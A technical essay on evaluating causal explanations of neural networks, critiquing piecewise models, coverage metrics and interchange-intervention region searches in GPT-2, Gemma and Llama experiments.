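Li and colleagues stay closer to the original cliques. They draw an edge only if the swaps succeed in both directions, and they accept a set if at least 98 percent of its pairs have an edge. They relax the strict rule to reduce the computation needed for the search and to prevent a few failed swaps from breaking up an otherwise coherent region. In the example with 500 couples, their rule would accept all 1,000 inputs.

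The search runs separately from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. At each step it adds the input that leaves the set with the highest density of edges, and it stops when any addition would bring the density below 0.98. The largest of the ten sets becomes a region if it has at least two inputs. The algorithm then removes those inputs, recomputes the degrees and starts again, up to a maximum number of regions that the researcher sets. This search handles the two groups of 300 correctly because each choice depends on the set built so far, so from any starting input it first adds the rest of that input's group.

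Li and colleagues apply the search to one explanation at a time, to separate the inputs it fits from those it doesn't. The search can therefore return several regions for the same explanation, such as the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities in their language task. Pîslar and colleagues instead choose among several explanations for each input.

The two thresholds can't be compared directly, because a pair that succeeds in only one direction counts half towards $\lambda$ and nothing towards density. For example, if 60 percent of a set's pairs succeed in both directions and the other 40 percent succeed in only one, the set has an IIA of 0.8 but a density of 0.6. A set with a density of 0.98 has an IIA of at least 0.98.

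Neither method keeps the requirement, used in 2020 and 2021, that some successful swaps change the output. A region containing only English-speaking cities, where no swap should change the answer, passes the near-clique search but would have failed the 2021 rule.

### What coverage counts

Pîslar and colleagues judge a piecewise model by its IIA and by its coverage, which they call strength. If $\Delta_{\text{trivial}}$ is the region of the trivial model and there are $N$ possible inputs,

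$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{N}.$$

There is a trade-off between the two measures. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA but a coverage of 0, while assigning every input to one explanation gives a coverage of 1 and whatever IIA that explanation has. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, since any explanation covers every input at $\lambda = 0$. A combination is evaluated by comparing its coverage with that of its parts at the same $\lambda$. For GPT-2 small, the combination covers more inputs than its parts do at high thresholds.

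Coverage gives equal credit to explanations that differ greatly in how informative they are. In the addition task, "the network still holds X separately" counts for as much as "the network has added X and Y". The logic task is a more extreme case. Its prompts have the form op1(op2(X) B op3(Y)), where each op either negates a value or leaves it alone and B is "and" or "or". One candidate variable is the value of the bracket before op1 is applied. In 32 of the 64 inputs, op1 changes nothing, so the bracket's value is already the answer and the explanation makes the same predictions as the trivial model. A region made up of these 32 inputs would still have a coverage of 0.5.

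Coverage also doesn't depend on the number of regions. A coverage of 0.8 can mean that one explanation accounts for 800 of 1,000 inputs, or that eight explanations account for 100 each. Most people would consider the first better, and the second also leaves far more pairs untested.

Coverage also doesn't depend on how hard the regions are to describe. The greedy algorithm sorts inputs by degree without using the numbers in them, so it returns a list of inputs rather than a short rule. One way to measure the difference is to count the yes-or-no answers needed to specify a region. A single rule of the form "this number is at most that value" takes about five, while an arbitrary set of 300 inputs out of 1,000 takes about 876. A researcher could subtract a penalty based on this count from coverage, or report the count alongside it, which would make a piecewise model with many irregular regions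 look much less impressive.

### What an average threshold lets in

Coverage also counts inputs that an explanation doesn't fit at all, because $\lambda$ applies to the average over a region and not to each input. Suppose 100 inputs are mutually consistent, so that all 4,950 pairs have weight 1. Now add inputs on which the explanation never works, with weight 0 to every other input. With 11 of them the region has 6,105 pairs and an IIA of 0.81, which still passes at $\lambda = 0.8$. A twelfth brings it down to 0.796. The allowance grows with the size of the region:

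| Threshold | Failing inputs admitted by 100 consistent ones | Failing inputs admitted by 1,000 consistent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 117 |

In a large region, the share of inputs without edges can reach $1-\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is about 10.6 percent at $\lambda = 0.8$. The greedy algorithm sorts these inputs last but keeps adding them until the average falls to the threshold. In a task with 1,000 inputs, an explanation that works perfectly among 895 of them and never works on the other 105 therefore gets a coverage of 1 at $\lambda = 0.8$.

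The rule could prevent this by requiring each input in a region to have an average weight of at least $\lambda$ with the region's other inputs. The 11 failing inputs would then drop out because their average is 0, and the 100 consistent ones would stay. Coverage would usually fall, but it would include only inputs that the explanation fits.

Selection is a subtler problem, because the algorithm chooses a region using the same swaps that determine its score. If an explanation is about equally wrong everywhere, so that each swap fails with probability 0.3 regardless of the input, there is no real region to find. Yet among 1,000 inputs, some sets will score above 0.7 by luck, and a counting argument like the one for BERT's cliques shows that sets with an IIA of 0.8 can have up to about 120 inputs. A region of 600 is too large to be explained this way, but one of 50 might be noise, especially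 if the algorithm finds it late, among the remaining inputs. Checking a suspect region requires inputs that weren't used to choose it. The addition graphs leave none, because they contain all 1,000 inputs. Li and colleagues sample from larger input spaces, so they can test their classifiers on new inputs.

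## Whether combining explains more: the GPT-2 addition and logic experiments

Pîslar and colleagues tested piecewise models on adding three numbers and evaluating short logical expressions. For each task, they measured how many inputs a combination of explanations covers at a given IIA and compared this with each explanation alone. The combinations covered more inputs at high IIA thresholds. Some of that gain was certain in advance, so how large it was matters more than whether there was one.

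### The two experiments

For each task, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 small that picks an answer from a fixed list instead of predicting the next word, training it on 2,560 prompts until it made no mistakes. They then trained an alignment for each explanation with DAS, built the evaluation graphs, and ran the greedy algorithm at the four thresholds from 1 to 0.8.

| | Addition | Logic |
|---|---|---|
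| Possible inputs | 1,000 | 64 |
| Layer examined | 7 | 10 |
| Tokens in a prompt | 6 | 15 |
| Numbers in the layer's activity | 4,608 | 11,520 |
| Dimensions of each subspace | 256 | 256 |
| Pairs used to train each alignment | 256,000 | 4,096 |

Layer 7 lies in the middle of the gradual transition from separate numbers to a finished sum. The logic experiment uses layer 10 because the scores of the different explanations begin to separate there.

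The logic prompts have the form described earlier, op1(op2(X) B op3(Y)), where op1, op2 and op3 are optional negations and B is a connective. The obvious procedure computes X′ = op2(X) and Y′ = op3(Y), joins them as Q = X′ B Y′, and then computes the output O = op1(Q).

The other procedure uses De Morgan's laws, by which "not (p and q)" equals "(not p) or (not q)", and "not (p or q)" equals "(not p) and (not q)". It first moves op1 inside the bracket, which gives V = op1(X′) and W = op1(Y′). If op1 negates, it also turns "and" into "or" or the reverse, and the resulting connective is B′. The answer is V B′ W. (The main text of the paper has op3 moving inside the bracket, a slip for op1, which the appendix uses.)

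When X and Y are both true, "not (not X and Y)" is true whether we evaluate it from the inside out or use De Morgan's laws. In the first method, X′ is false, Y′ is true and Q is false. In the second, V is true, B′ is "or" and W is false.

As in the addition task, each explanation has a single intermediate variable P. In twelve of the thirteen explanations, P holds one of the six inputs (X, Y, B and the three ops), one of the inside-out quantities X′, Y′ and Q, or one of the De Morgan quantities V, W and B′. In the thirteenth, the trivial model, P holds the answer O. DAS can always find a perfect alignment for the trivial model in this task, because the differences between 64 patterns of activity span at most 63 dimensions, so a 256-dimensional subspace can contain them all and carry over the source's answer.

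Swaps can distinguish the two procedures on some pairs of inputs. Suppose the base is "not (true and true)" and the source is "(false and true)", with no negation. X′ and V are both false in the source. If the swapped part holds X′, the new answer should be "not (false and true)", which is true. If it holds V, the new answer should be "false or false", which is false, because in the base B′ is "or" and W is false. The two hypotheses disagree on a quarter of all swaps, because they differ only when op1 negates in exactly one of the two inputs, and then only half the time.

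### What the combinations covered

For the logic task, Pîslar and colleagues give these figures at a threshold of 1, where every swap inside a region must succeed in both directions:

| Explanations | Coverage of each alone | Coverage combined |
|---|---|---|
| X with X′ | 50% or less | 75% |
| op2 with X′ | 50% or less | 75% |
| op2 with V | below 50% | 88% |

Of the 64 inputs, 75 percent is 48 and 88 percent is 56. At a threshold of 0.8, each explanation covers all 64 on its own, so combining explanations cannot increase coverage.

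The addition results appear as plots, with no percentages in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. At high thresholds, combining X or Y with X + Y covers more inputs than the separate explanations do. The same is true of combining Z with Y + Z or with X + Z. Combining all the non-trivial explanations gives the highest coverage. At a threshold of 0.8, the differences disappear.

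Most of these pairs join an earlier and a later stage of one procedure. Combining X with X + Y, for example, means claiming that at layer 7 GPT-2 still holds X separately for some inputs and has already added Y for others. Such a model describes how far the computation has got on each input, and it doesn't require the network to use different procedures for different inputs.

The result for op2 combined with V is harder to interpret, because V belongs to the De Morgan procedure. If op1 is the same in the base and the source, V and X′ make identical predictions. A region for V therefore supports De Morgan over the inside-out procedure only if it contains inputs with both versions of op1. The paper doesn't list the inputs in each region, so we can't tell from the 88 percent which procedure GPT-2 uses.

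In the introduction, Pîslar and colleagues write that combined models provide stronger hypotheses "at every level of faithfulness", which the tie at 0.8 contradicts. Their conclusion is narrower and emphasises thresholds from 0.9 to 1. In the abstract, they also present the method as providing the most accurate combination at a given level of faithfulness, although a greedy search can miss the best one. Their most ambitious claim is that GPT-2 is in different computational states for different inputs, and that a model with such states describes GPT-2 more accurately than any of the original explanations.

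The paper describes both tasks as toy tasks, chosen to be simple enough for clear analysis, and the experiments as proofs of concept. The logic task is small even for a toy task, with only 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 trained for 50 passes over 2,560 prompts, so it saw each input about 2,000 times on average and could have memorised the answers without learning either procedure.

### A gain that the algorithm guarantees

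The greedy algorithm first picks the explanation that covers the most inputs on its own and assigns it all of those inputs. Later steps only add inputs to the piecewise model, so the combination covers at least as many inputs as the best single explanation, whatever happens inside the network.

Some gain is likely even if the second explanation is poor, because at a threshold of 1, two leftover inputs are enough to form a region if both swaps between them succeed.

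The guarantee is slightly weaker in the worked example with eight inputs, where the explanation with the highest overall IIA goes first. At a threshold of 1, the order doesn't affect the argument. A clique that loses members is still a clique, so the other explanation can keep what remains of its largest set. But at lower thresholds, losing a few well-connected inputs can bring the rest of a set below λ.

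Higher coverage is therefore not a finding in itself, though the size of the gain could be. The logic gains look substantial at first. Suppose each explanation has one region, no larger than what that explanation covers on its own. The smaller region must then contain at least 16 inputs in the 75 percent combinations and at least 25 in the 88 percent combination.

### What a subspace with no effect would score

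For comparison, suppose DAS returned a subspace that doesn't affect the output. A swap would still succeed whenever the high-level model predicts no change, as with the BERT vectors that had no effect.

In the logic task, the X′ hypothesis often predicts that a swap won't change the answer. It predicts a new answer only if X′ differs between base and source and the base's answer depends on X′. In half of the inputs, the answer doesn't depend on X′. If the bracket is "X′ and false", for example, it is false whatever X′ is. The inactive subspace therefore passes 3,008 of the 4,032 swaps between different inputs, an IIA of 74.6 percent.

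It also has a perfect region. The 32 inputs whose answer doesn't depend on X′ form a clique, since no swap among them should change any answer. No larger clique is possible, because it would have to contain an input whose answer does depend on X′. Every other member would then need the same X′ as that input, which limits the clique to 32. Coverage at a threshold of 1 is therefore exactly 50 percent.

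Among the 32 remaining inputs, the op2 hypothesis, also with an inactive subspace, predicts no change between those with the same op2. Adding it gives a second region of 16 inputs, so the two hypotheses together cover 48 inputs, or 75 percent. Using X instead of op2 gives the same result.

These figures match those that Pîslar and colleagues report for the combinations with X′. The researchers would have found the same rise from 50 to 75 percent if the subspaces had done nothing, so the rise isn't evidence that the two explanations describe GPT-2.

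But the subspaces were probably active, because full coverage at a threshold of 0.8 requires an IIA of at least 0.8 over all 64 inputs, and an inactive subspace for X′ reaches only 0.746. The result for op2 combined with V is also harder to dismiss, because two inactive subspaces would again cover 75 percent of inputs, eight inputs fewer than the reported 88 percent. Oddly, op2 and V each cover less than 50 percent alone, so at a threshold of 1 each did worse than a subspace with no effect.

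This problem affects the addition task much less because a swap usually should change the sum. An inactive subspace for X passes only when base and source have the same X, which happens in about one pair in ten. The largest perfect region for such a subspace has 100 inputs, such as all those with X = 1. An inactive subspace for X + Y could then add 90 more, such as the remaining inputs where X + Y = 11. Combining the two inactive subspaces would raise coverage from 10 to 19 percent. Coverage well above that would have to come from subspaces that affect the output, so it matters that the percentages for this task are missing.

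### Controls that would give the gain a meaning

Pîslar and colleagues compare each combination with the individual explanations in it. They don't report results for one explanation given several regions, for randomly chosen regions, or on swaps that weren't used to choose the regions.

Allowing one explanation several regions would separate the benefit of a second explanation from the benefit of a second region. In the inactive example, a second region for X′ can cover another 16 of the remaining 32 inputs, those with the same X′. X′ alone then covers 75 percent of inputs, as much as X′ combined with op2. With the real alignments, the same comparison would show whether op2 explains inputs that X′ can't, or whether the gain comes only from allowing a second region.

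Another baseline is a region chosen at random, whose expected IIA equals the explanation's IIA over all inputs. The difference between this baseline and the selected region's IIA shows how much the selection achieves. A stricter test would shuffle the edge weights of each evaluation graph and run the same greedy search, to measure how much coverage the search finds by chance. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used matched random partitions as a control for circuits. Outside the clearest cases, their groups were not consistently more structured than the random ones.

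Fresh swaps would guard against overfitting in both the alignments and the choice of regions. DAS trained each logic alignment on 4,096 examples, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs allow. A 256-dimensional subspace of an 11,520-dimensional space takes about 2.9 million numbers to specify, so the alignment had ample freedom to fit particular pairs. Training lasted only about 160 updates, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. The swaps used to select and score the regions probably include many of these training pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats selection among many candidates as a general weakness of such evaluations, and twelve explanations already allow 66 combinations of two.

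Even without new inputs, a researcher could hold out a random half of the swaps from training and selection, then score the regions on that half. By the standard bound in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, about 740 randomly drawn swaps are enough to estimate a region's IIA to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Li and colleagues later ran a related check on the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, using a task that required it to recall items from a list. When a simple rule based on the item's position assigned unseen prompts to a well-explained region, the IIA on those prompts was 90 percent. A classifier that used the network's internal features raised this to 98 percent.

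### Inputs covered and swaps tested

Coverage is a count of inputs, but the evidence for an explanation comes from swaps between pairs of inputs. Predictions for swaps between inputs from different regions are undefined or untested, so coverage and evidence can grow at very different rates.

The 64 logic inputs form 2,016 pairs. The split into 32 and 16 inputs below is invented for illustration:

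| Regions | Coverage | Pairs tested | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region of 32 | 50% | 496 | 24.6% |
| Regions of 32 and 16 | 75% | 616 | 30.6% |
| One region of 48 | 75% | 1,128 | 56.0% |

Adding the second region raises coverage by 25 percentage points but raises the share of tested pairs by only 6 points. A single explanation covering the same 48 inputs would have passed a test on almost twice as many pairs.

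The actual split between the regions can't change this much. If neither region has more than 32 inputs, the most even division is 24 and 24, which leaves 27.4 percent of pairs in the test. For the combination with 88 percent coverage, about 38 percent of pairs remain in the test.

A single explanation applied to every input looks better by this count. Each single explanation reaches full coverage at a threshold of 0.8, so it correctly predicts at least 3,226 of the 4,032 swaps between different inputs. The piecewise model with regions of 32 and 16 correctly predicts 1,232 swaps and has no score for the other 2,800. However, a reader knows where to trust the piecewise model, whereas the single explanation may fail on up to 806 swaps that the reader can't identify in advance. The figure of 3,226 is also modest, since an inactive subspace for X′ would already get 3,008 right.

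## Using the regions to find a better single model

Li and colleagues use regions to correct an explanation, whereas a piecewise model assigns the inputs on which it fails to another explanation. If an explanation holds on one set of inputs and fails on the rest, the difference between the two sets may point to something the explanation left out. A researcher can then write a richer model and test it on all inputs, without regions.

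### From failed swaps to a classifier

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose an explanation and align its intermediate variable with a part of the network.
3. Run swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, and use the near-clique search to collect groups whose members can replace one another. The inputs left over form a last group, where the explanation mostly fails.
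4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The first step keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the explanation and not a sign that the network can't do the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, filters its inputs in the same way. Because of this filtering, the explanation can't account for the network's mistakes.

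The third step takes a lot of computation, since even a sample of 512 inputs requires 261,632 swaps. With the classifier, the researcher doesn't have to run more swaps for every new input. The classifier can also turn a list of inputs into a description. Li and colleagues train one kind of classifier on properties that a person has labelled, such as whether "A and B" is true, which can produce a short rule. They train another kind on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A penalty on the weights pushes this classifier to rely on few features, so that a person can inspect them.

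### A part that holds less than the explanation claims

In Li and colleagues' logic task, GPT-2 small reads a sequence of six items and evaluates "(A and B) or C". A is true if the third and fifth items differ, B is true if the first and sixth differ, and C is true if the second and fourth are the same. Each prompt begins with five solved examples. After training on 2,048 prompts, the network was 99.7 percent accurate.

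Li and colleagues began with the explanation that part of layer 7 holds the final answer. This is the trivial model again, but here it can fail because DAS was limited to one direction at one token, which may not contain the answer.

Suppose that this direction holds only C. Write $D$ for "A and B", and use the subscripts $b$ and $s$ for base and source. The swap replaces the base's C and leaves its $D$ alone, so the network outputs $D_b \lor C_s$, where $\lor$ means "or". The explanation predicts the source's whole answer, $D_s \lor C_s$. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, $D$ is true for a quarter of inputs, which gives four cases:

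| $D$ in the base | $D$ in the source | Share of swaps | Network's output | Predicted output | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | $C_s$ | $C_s$ | 1 |
| false | true | 3/16 | $C_s$ | true | 0.5 |
| true | false | 3/16 | true | $C_s$ | 0.5 |
| true | true | 1/16 | true | true | 1 |

The overall figure is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \tfrac{9}{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{13}{16} = 0.8125.$$

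The measured figure is about 0.78, and the gap is small enough that it could come from noise in the network or from the make-up of the data. For example, the same calculation would give 0.78 if $D$ were true for a third of the inputs instead of a quarter.

Two regions have perfect scores, but one score is much stronger evidence than the other. Where $D$ is false, the answer equals C, and half of the swaps should change the answer from its value on the base input. A part with no effect would score only 50 percent, so a perfect score is good evidence that the part carries C. Where $D$ is true, the answer is true for every input, so no swap should change it and a part with no effect would also get a perfect score.

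The regions aren't unique either. In this idealised case, the inputs where $C$ is true also form a perfect region, because the network outputs "true" after every swap among them, as predicted. They make up half of the inputs, while those where $D$ is false make up three quarters. Li and colleagues' search found the larger region, but a greedy search that included an input with both $C$ and $D$ true early on could end up with the smaller one, which gives a much less useful hint.

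The aligned part's location, token position 77, independently supports their diagnosis. If every item, punctuation mark and label takes one token, the five solved examples fill positions 0 to 69, and position 77 is the comma after the fourth item. The part can't hold the finished answer, because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and by that comma has processed the two items that determine C but not the fifth and sixth, which it needs for A and B.

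### Repeating the diagnosis

The first round suggests replacing the single variable for the answer with two, $D$ and C. Li and colleagues then looked for $D$. They found a nearly perfect alignment at position 81, which by the same count is the equals sign at the end of the prompt, and a weaker one at position 78 in layer 5. Searching for regions again with the weaker alignment produced two groups, both with a high IIA, and A was false throughout the first group. They concluded that $D$ in turn depends on two separate variables, A and B.

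This second round is weaker evidence than the first. If A is false in both base and source, then "A and B" is false in both, so no swap should change the answer. Success in that region is automatic, as it was where $D$ was true in the first round.

By position 78, the fifth item, the network can compute A but not B. A separate alignment search found A there. If the part holds only A, the idealised IIA for the claim that it holds $D$ is 87.5 percent overall, 100 percent where A is false and 75 percent where A is true. But a part with no effect would score 81.25 percent overall, so the overall figure alone is weak evidence of what the part holds. The search for A and the order of the items are better evidence than the regions.

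Together, the two rounds give the full procedure: compute A, B and C, combine A and B into $D$, then combine $D$ with C. Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses this procedure rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Swaps can distinguish the two. If $D$ and C are both false in the base, and $D$ is false but C is true in the source, moving only $D$ should leave the answer false. If the network had stored "A or C" and "B or C", both would be true in the source, and moving them would make the answer true. The nearly perfect alignment for $D$ supports the first procedure.

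The regions led Li and colleagues to test $D$, but the test that produced that alignment was an ordinary one over all the inputs. They describe the procedure as recovered from scratch, which slightly overstates the result, because they had designed the task and already had labels for A, B, C and $D$. Someone studying an unfamiliar task would get a list of inputs and have to notice what they have in common.

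### Refining compared with combining

Pîslar and colleagues describe their own approach as combining and weakening hypotheses, since each explanation now covers only the inputs it fits. Refinement instead strengthens the hypothesis, because the richer model has more variables and must still predict what happens on every input.

In the logic task, a piecewise model could describe the part as holding the answer when $D$ is false and leave the other inputs unexplained. It would cover 75 percent of inputs with perfect IIA, but only 9/16 of all swaps would test it. In the refined explanation, the part holds $C$. In the idealised case, this explanation has perfect IIA over all swaps, including those between the regions. It also explains why the original claim worked where it did, and it requires no new alignment for this part.

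Refinement is therefore preferable when it succeeds. But a researcher can always make it appear to succeed by adding the region itself as a variable. The model "if the input is in region 1, use rule 1; otherwise, use rule 2" has no regions and one more variable than before, but it is still the piecewise model in another form. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the network represents the added variable. Li and colleagues had this evidence for $D$ in the logic task, because they could locate it in the network and swap it separately from $C$.

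### A boundary that follows list position

The second experiment uses a task where refinement is harder. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as who filled the cup. According to an explanation from earlier research on how language models track such pairings, the model finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then retrieves the name from that position. If the source question is about the second statement and the base question is about the seventh, a swap should make the model give the name from the base's second statement.

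Li and colleagues replaced all the activity at the last token in layer 15. The swap worked in both directions for only 24 percent of pairs. A poorly chosen subspace can't explain the failures, since the swap replaced all the activity, but it may carry over more than the position. The search then put questions about the first three statements and the last one in one group, and questions about the other six in another.

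They tested two classifiers on new prompts:

| How the classifier assigns a prompt to the well-explained region | IIA in the region | Pairs that succeed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| The question concerns the first three statements or the last | 90% | 81% |
| Features of the network's internal activity | 98% | 97% |

These scores mean more than those in the logic task's second region. With questions spread evenly over four positions, a swap with no effect would pass only when base and source ask about the same position. That would give a score of 25 percent, far below 90 percent.

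The classifier based on internal features does better than the position rule, so position doesn't fully determine which prompts work. Some prompts about the third statement may work while others fail. But the classifier is less clear than the position rule, because it requires running the network and a sparse autoencoder, whereas anyone can apply the position rule by reading the prompt. A stricter classifier can also score higher by admitting fewer prompts, so a fair comparison needs the share of prompts that each one admits.

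If questions are spread evenly, the region contains 40 percent of the prompts but only 16 percent of the pairs used in swaps. At a success rate of 81 percent, those pairs account for about 13 of the 24 percentage points. The other 84 percent of pairs account for the remaining 11 points, and only about one in eight of them succeeds in both directions.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found that the positional explanation works well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle, where the signal for position becomes blurred and two other mechanisms help find the answer. Li and colleagues recover this boundary from the swaps alone, without first plotting the results by position. This is a useful check on the method because independent evidence supports the boundary.

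That evidence also suggests that the boundary marks a real but gradual change in how the network works. The rule "first three or last" divides that change at a convenient place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the problem grows as the list gets longer, so the rule probably wouldn't carry over to a list of twenty.

Li and colleagues' graph omits one clue about this change, which is whether a swap fails in one direction or both. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, a swap's success depends on the position it brings in. Moving the activity for the first statement into a prompt about the fifth should therefore often work, while the reverse should often fail. In the graph, such a pair looks the same as one where both swaps fail. Recording each direction separately would show which of the two inputs causes the failure.

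### Why swapping English for English tests little

The third experiment uses prompts about cities from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one fact that a network represents about something without changing the others. Copying the value of a language subspace from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model say that people in Paris speak Japanese, and the model should still say that Paris is in Europe. *RAVEL* calls the success rates on these two tests Cause and Iso (short for isolation).

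Ordinary DAS trains only for the first. Huang and colleagues introduced a version, multi-task DAS, that trains for both. Their results for language in Llama2-7B show how the two goals conflict:

| Method | Test prompts | Language changes as intended | Other facts stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | New cities | 74.0% | 36.3% |
| DAS | New wordings | 54.0% | 27.7% |
| Multi-task DAS | New cities | 51.7% | 86.4% |
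| Multi-task DAS | New wordings | 20.0% | 90.3% |

Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with multi-task DAS at layer 14. The overall IIA was only 14.3 percent, although they trained on language prompts five times as often as on the others.

The scores of about 98 percent within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups are very weak evidence that the subspace holds the language, because a swap between two cities with the same language shouldn't change the answer. A subspace with no effect would produce one perfect region for each language, and the search would find the largest first. English and Spanish come first in Huang and colleagues' list of the most frequent languages in the benchmark, so we should expect these two regions even from a subspace with no effect.

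The 98 percent figure isn't independent evidence either, because it matches the threshold of the near-clique search. Starting from a group of English-speaking cities with a perfect score, the search can add a few cities with other languages until the score falls to about 98 percent.

The low overall scores also roughly fit an inactive subspace. About 10 percent of all pairs succeeded in both directions. If 30 percent of the cities were English-speaking and 10 percent Spanish-speaking (invented figures), pairs within those two groups alone would make up 10 percent of the total. However, an inactive subspace would succeed in both directions or in neither, so its IIA should equal the share of pairs with an edge, about 10 percent. The reported IIA is 14.3 percent. If both figures describe the same pairs, about 9 percent of pairs succeeded in only one direction, so the subspace does change some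 answers.

Allowing more regions would help settle this. If the next groups were the third and fourth most common languages in the sample, the regions would reflect how frequent the answers are rather than anything specific to English or Spanish.

The results of Mueller and colleagues suggest that the problem lies partly in this particular subspace. They tested DAS for language in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the base prompts asked about language and half about something else, so a method could not score well by never changing the answer. DAS scored 63 percent on average and 70 percent at the best layer. To reach 70 percent, it must have succeeded on at least 40 percent of the language prompts, even if it made no errors on the others. The two tests differ in their prompts and training, but the gap between 40 and 14.3 percent is a reason not to conclude that the model lacks a usable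 representation of language.

The explanation may still be flawed. Huang and colleagues found that every supervised method they tried had trouble separating country from language, although language and continent can be separated. A network that stores a city's country and derives the language from it would have no separate language variable to find. In that case, the researcher would replace the two supposed variables with one, which is the opposite of the refinement in the logic task.

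### What failed swaps reveal about a boundary

The three experiments produce similar-looking regions for different reasons. In the logic task, the explanation left out a variable. In the list task, the network relies on different mechanisms to different degrees. In the language task, the regions mostly group inputs with the same answer. We can tell these cases apart by looking at which swaps between regions fail, but not from high scores inside the regions.

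Finding a better single model requires recording what the network outputs after a failed swap, which an evaluation graph discards. Consider a base in the logic task where $D$ and $C$ are false and a source where $D$ is true and $C$ is false. The original explanation predicts "true", but if the swapped part of the network holds only $C$, the output stays false. The richer model predicts that output, and in the idealised case it also predicts every other failure. If an explanation is missing a variable, its failures should follow a rule that a better model can include. A researcher should test that rule on swaps that were not used to find it, in case it fits only the failures that suggested it.

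When a subspace is inactive, the network instead keeps giving the base's own answer. For example, if most failed swaps from Madrid into London still produced "English", the language subspace would have no effect. It would have an effect, but not the intended one, if most of them produced some third language.

In the list task, many wrong answers come from statements close to the predicted one. This pattern fits a blurred signal for position better than a missing yes-or-no variable. Researchers also shouldn't count all failures alike, because a name from the neighbouring statement is more informative than one from the other end of the list.

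The regions may not reveal why a causal model fails. Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, and reached an IIA of 65 percent at the best layer. They suggest that the network may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace can capture. Dividing the inputs into regions wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the same inadequate alignment would determine the boundaries.

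A main limit of the method, according to Li and colleagues, is that the researcher must supply the task and a starting explanation. They therefore regard it as a structured search through possible programs rather than a general solution to interpretability. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) addresses the complementary problem of learning the high-level model directly from measurements of the low-level system. Its approach assumes that a low-rank graph generated the measurements, which means roughly that many measured variables influence one another through a small number of hidden ones.

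The experiments are also limited because they mostly involve explanations with a single intermediate variable. With several interacting variables, small errors in each alignment can add up until few pairs of inputs pass every swap. If the alignments for five variables each worked 95 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would work together only 77 percent of the time. Large regions with a high IIA could then be hard to find even if the explanation was correct, and the researcher would have no clear boundary to start diagnosing from.

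## Why success within a restricted region may prove little

The fewer inputs an explanation has to fit, the more wrong explanations fit them. For example, if each input consists of three yes-or-no values, there are 8 possible inputs and 256 possible rules for assigning each a yes-or-no answer. Knowing the answers for all 8 inputs leaves one rule, but knowing only 4 leaves 16. Swaps provide extra evidence about intermediate steps, but each swap needs a base input and a source input, so a smaller set of inputs also allows fewer swaps. A piecewise model confines each explanation to a region, which makes this problem hard to avoid.

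### An explanation that names the wrong cause

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a network with five variables, each 0 or 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are inputs, $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and $X_4$ copies $X_2$. The output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so only $X_1$ affects the output.

The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The alignment pairs $Y_2$ with $X_3$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$, which is reasonable, but it pairs $Y_1$ with $X_2$, the input that does nothing. Now suppose that the two inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur:

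| Input ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Intervention | Network ($X_2$, $X_3$, $X_5$) | High-level model ($Y_1$, $Y_2$, $Y_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set $X_3$ and $Y_2$ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set $X_3$ and $Y_2$ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | None | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

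The model matches the network on both permitted inputs, with and without interventions on the intermediate variable. It fails on the other two inputs even without an intervention. If we swap $X_3$ between inputs, the network outputs the source's $X_1$ while the model predicts the source's $X_2$. The IIA is therefore 100 percent on the permitted inputs and 50 percent across all four inputs.

Changing $X_2$ alone would expose the mistake, but that produces an input outside the permitted set. More swaps of $X_3$ inside the set can't expose it. Tracing the connections would reveal the mistake, because $X_2$ feeds only $X_4$, and changing $X_4$ never affects the output.

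One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs, because for any explanation that fits a network on a given set of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on that set but does not fit the explanation on the next input. The post's author found this unsurprising and said the puzzle was that the explanation misdescribes the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs. Another commenter would accept explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs if they include the condition, here $X_1 = X_2$. The author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

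The regions of a piecewise model are conditions of this kind. They are useful for knowing where the predictions hold, but an explanation can still be wrong about the cause inside its region.

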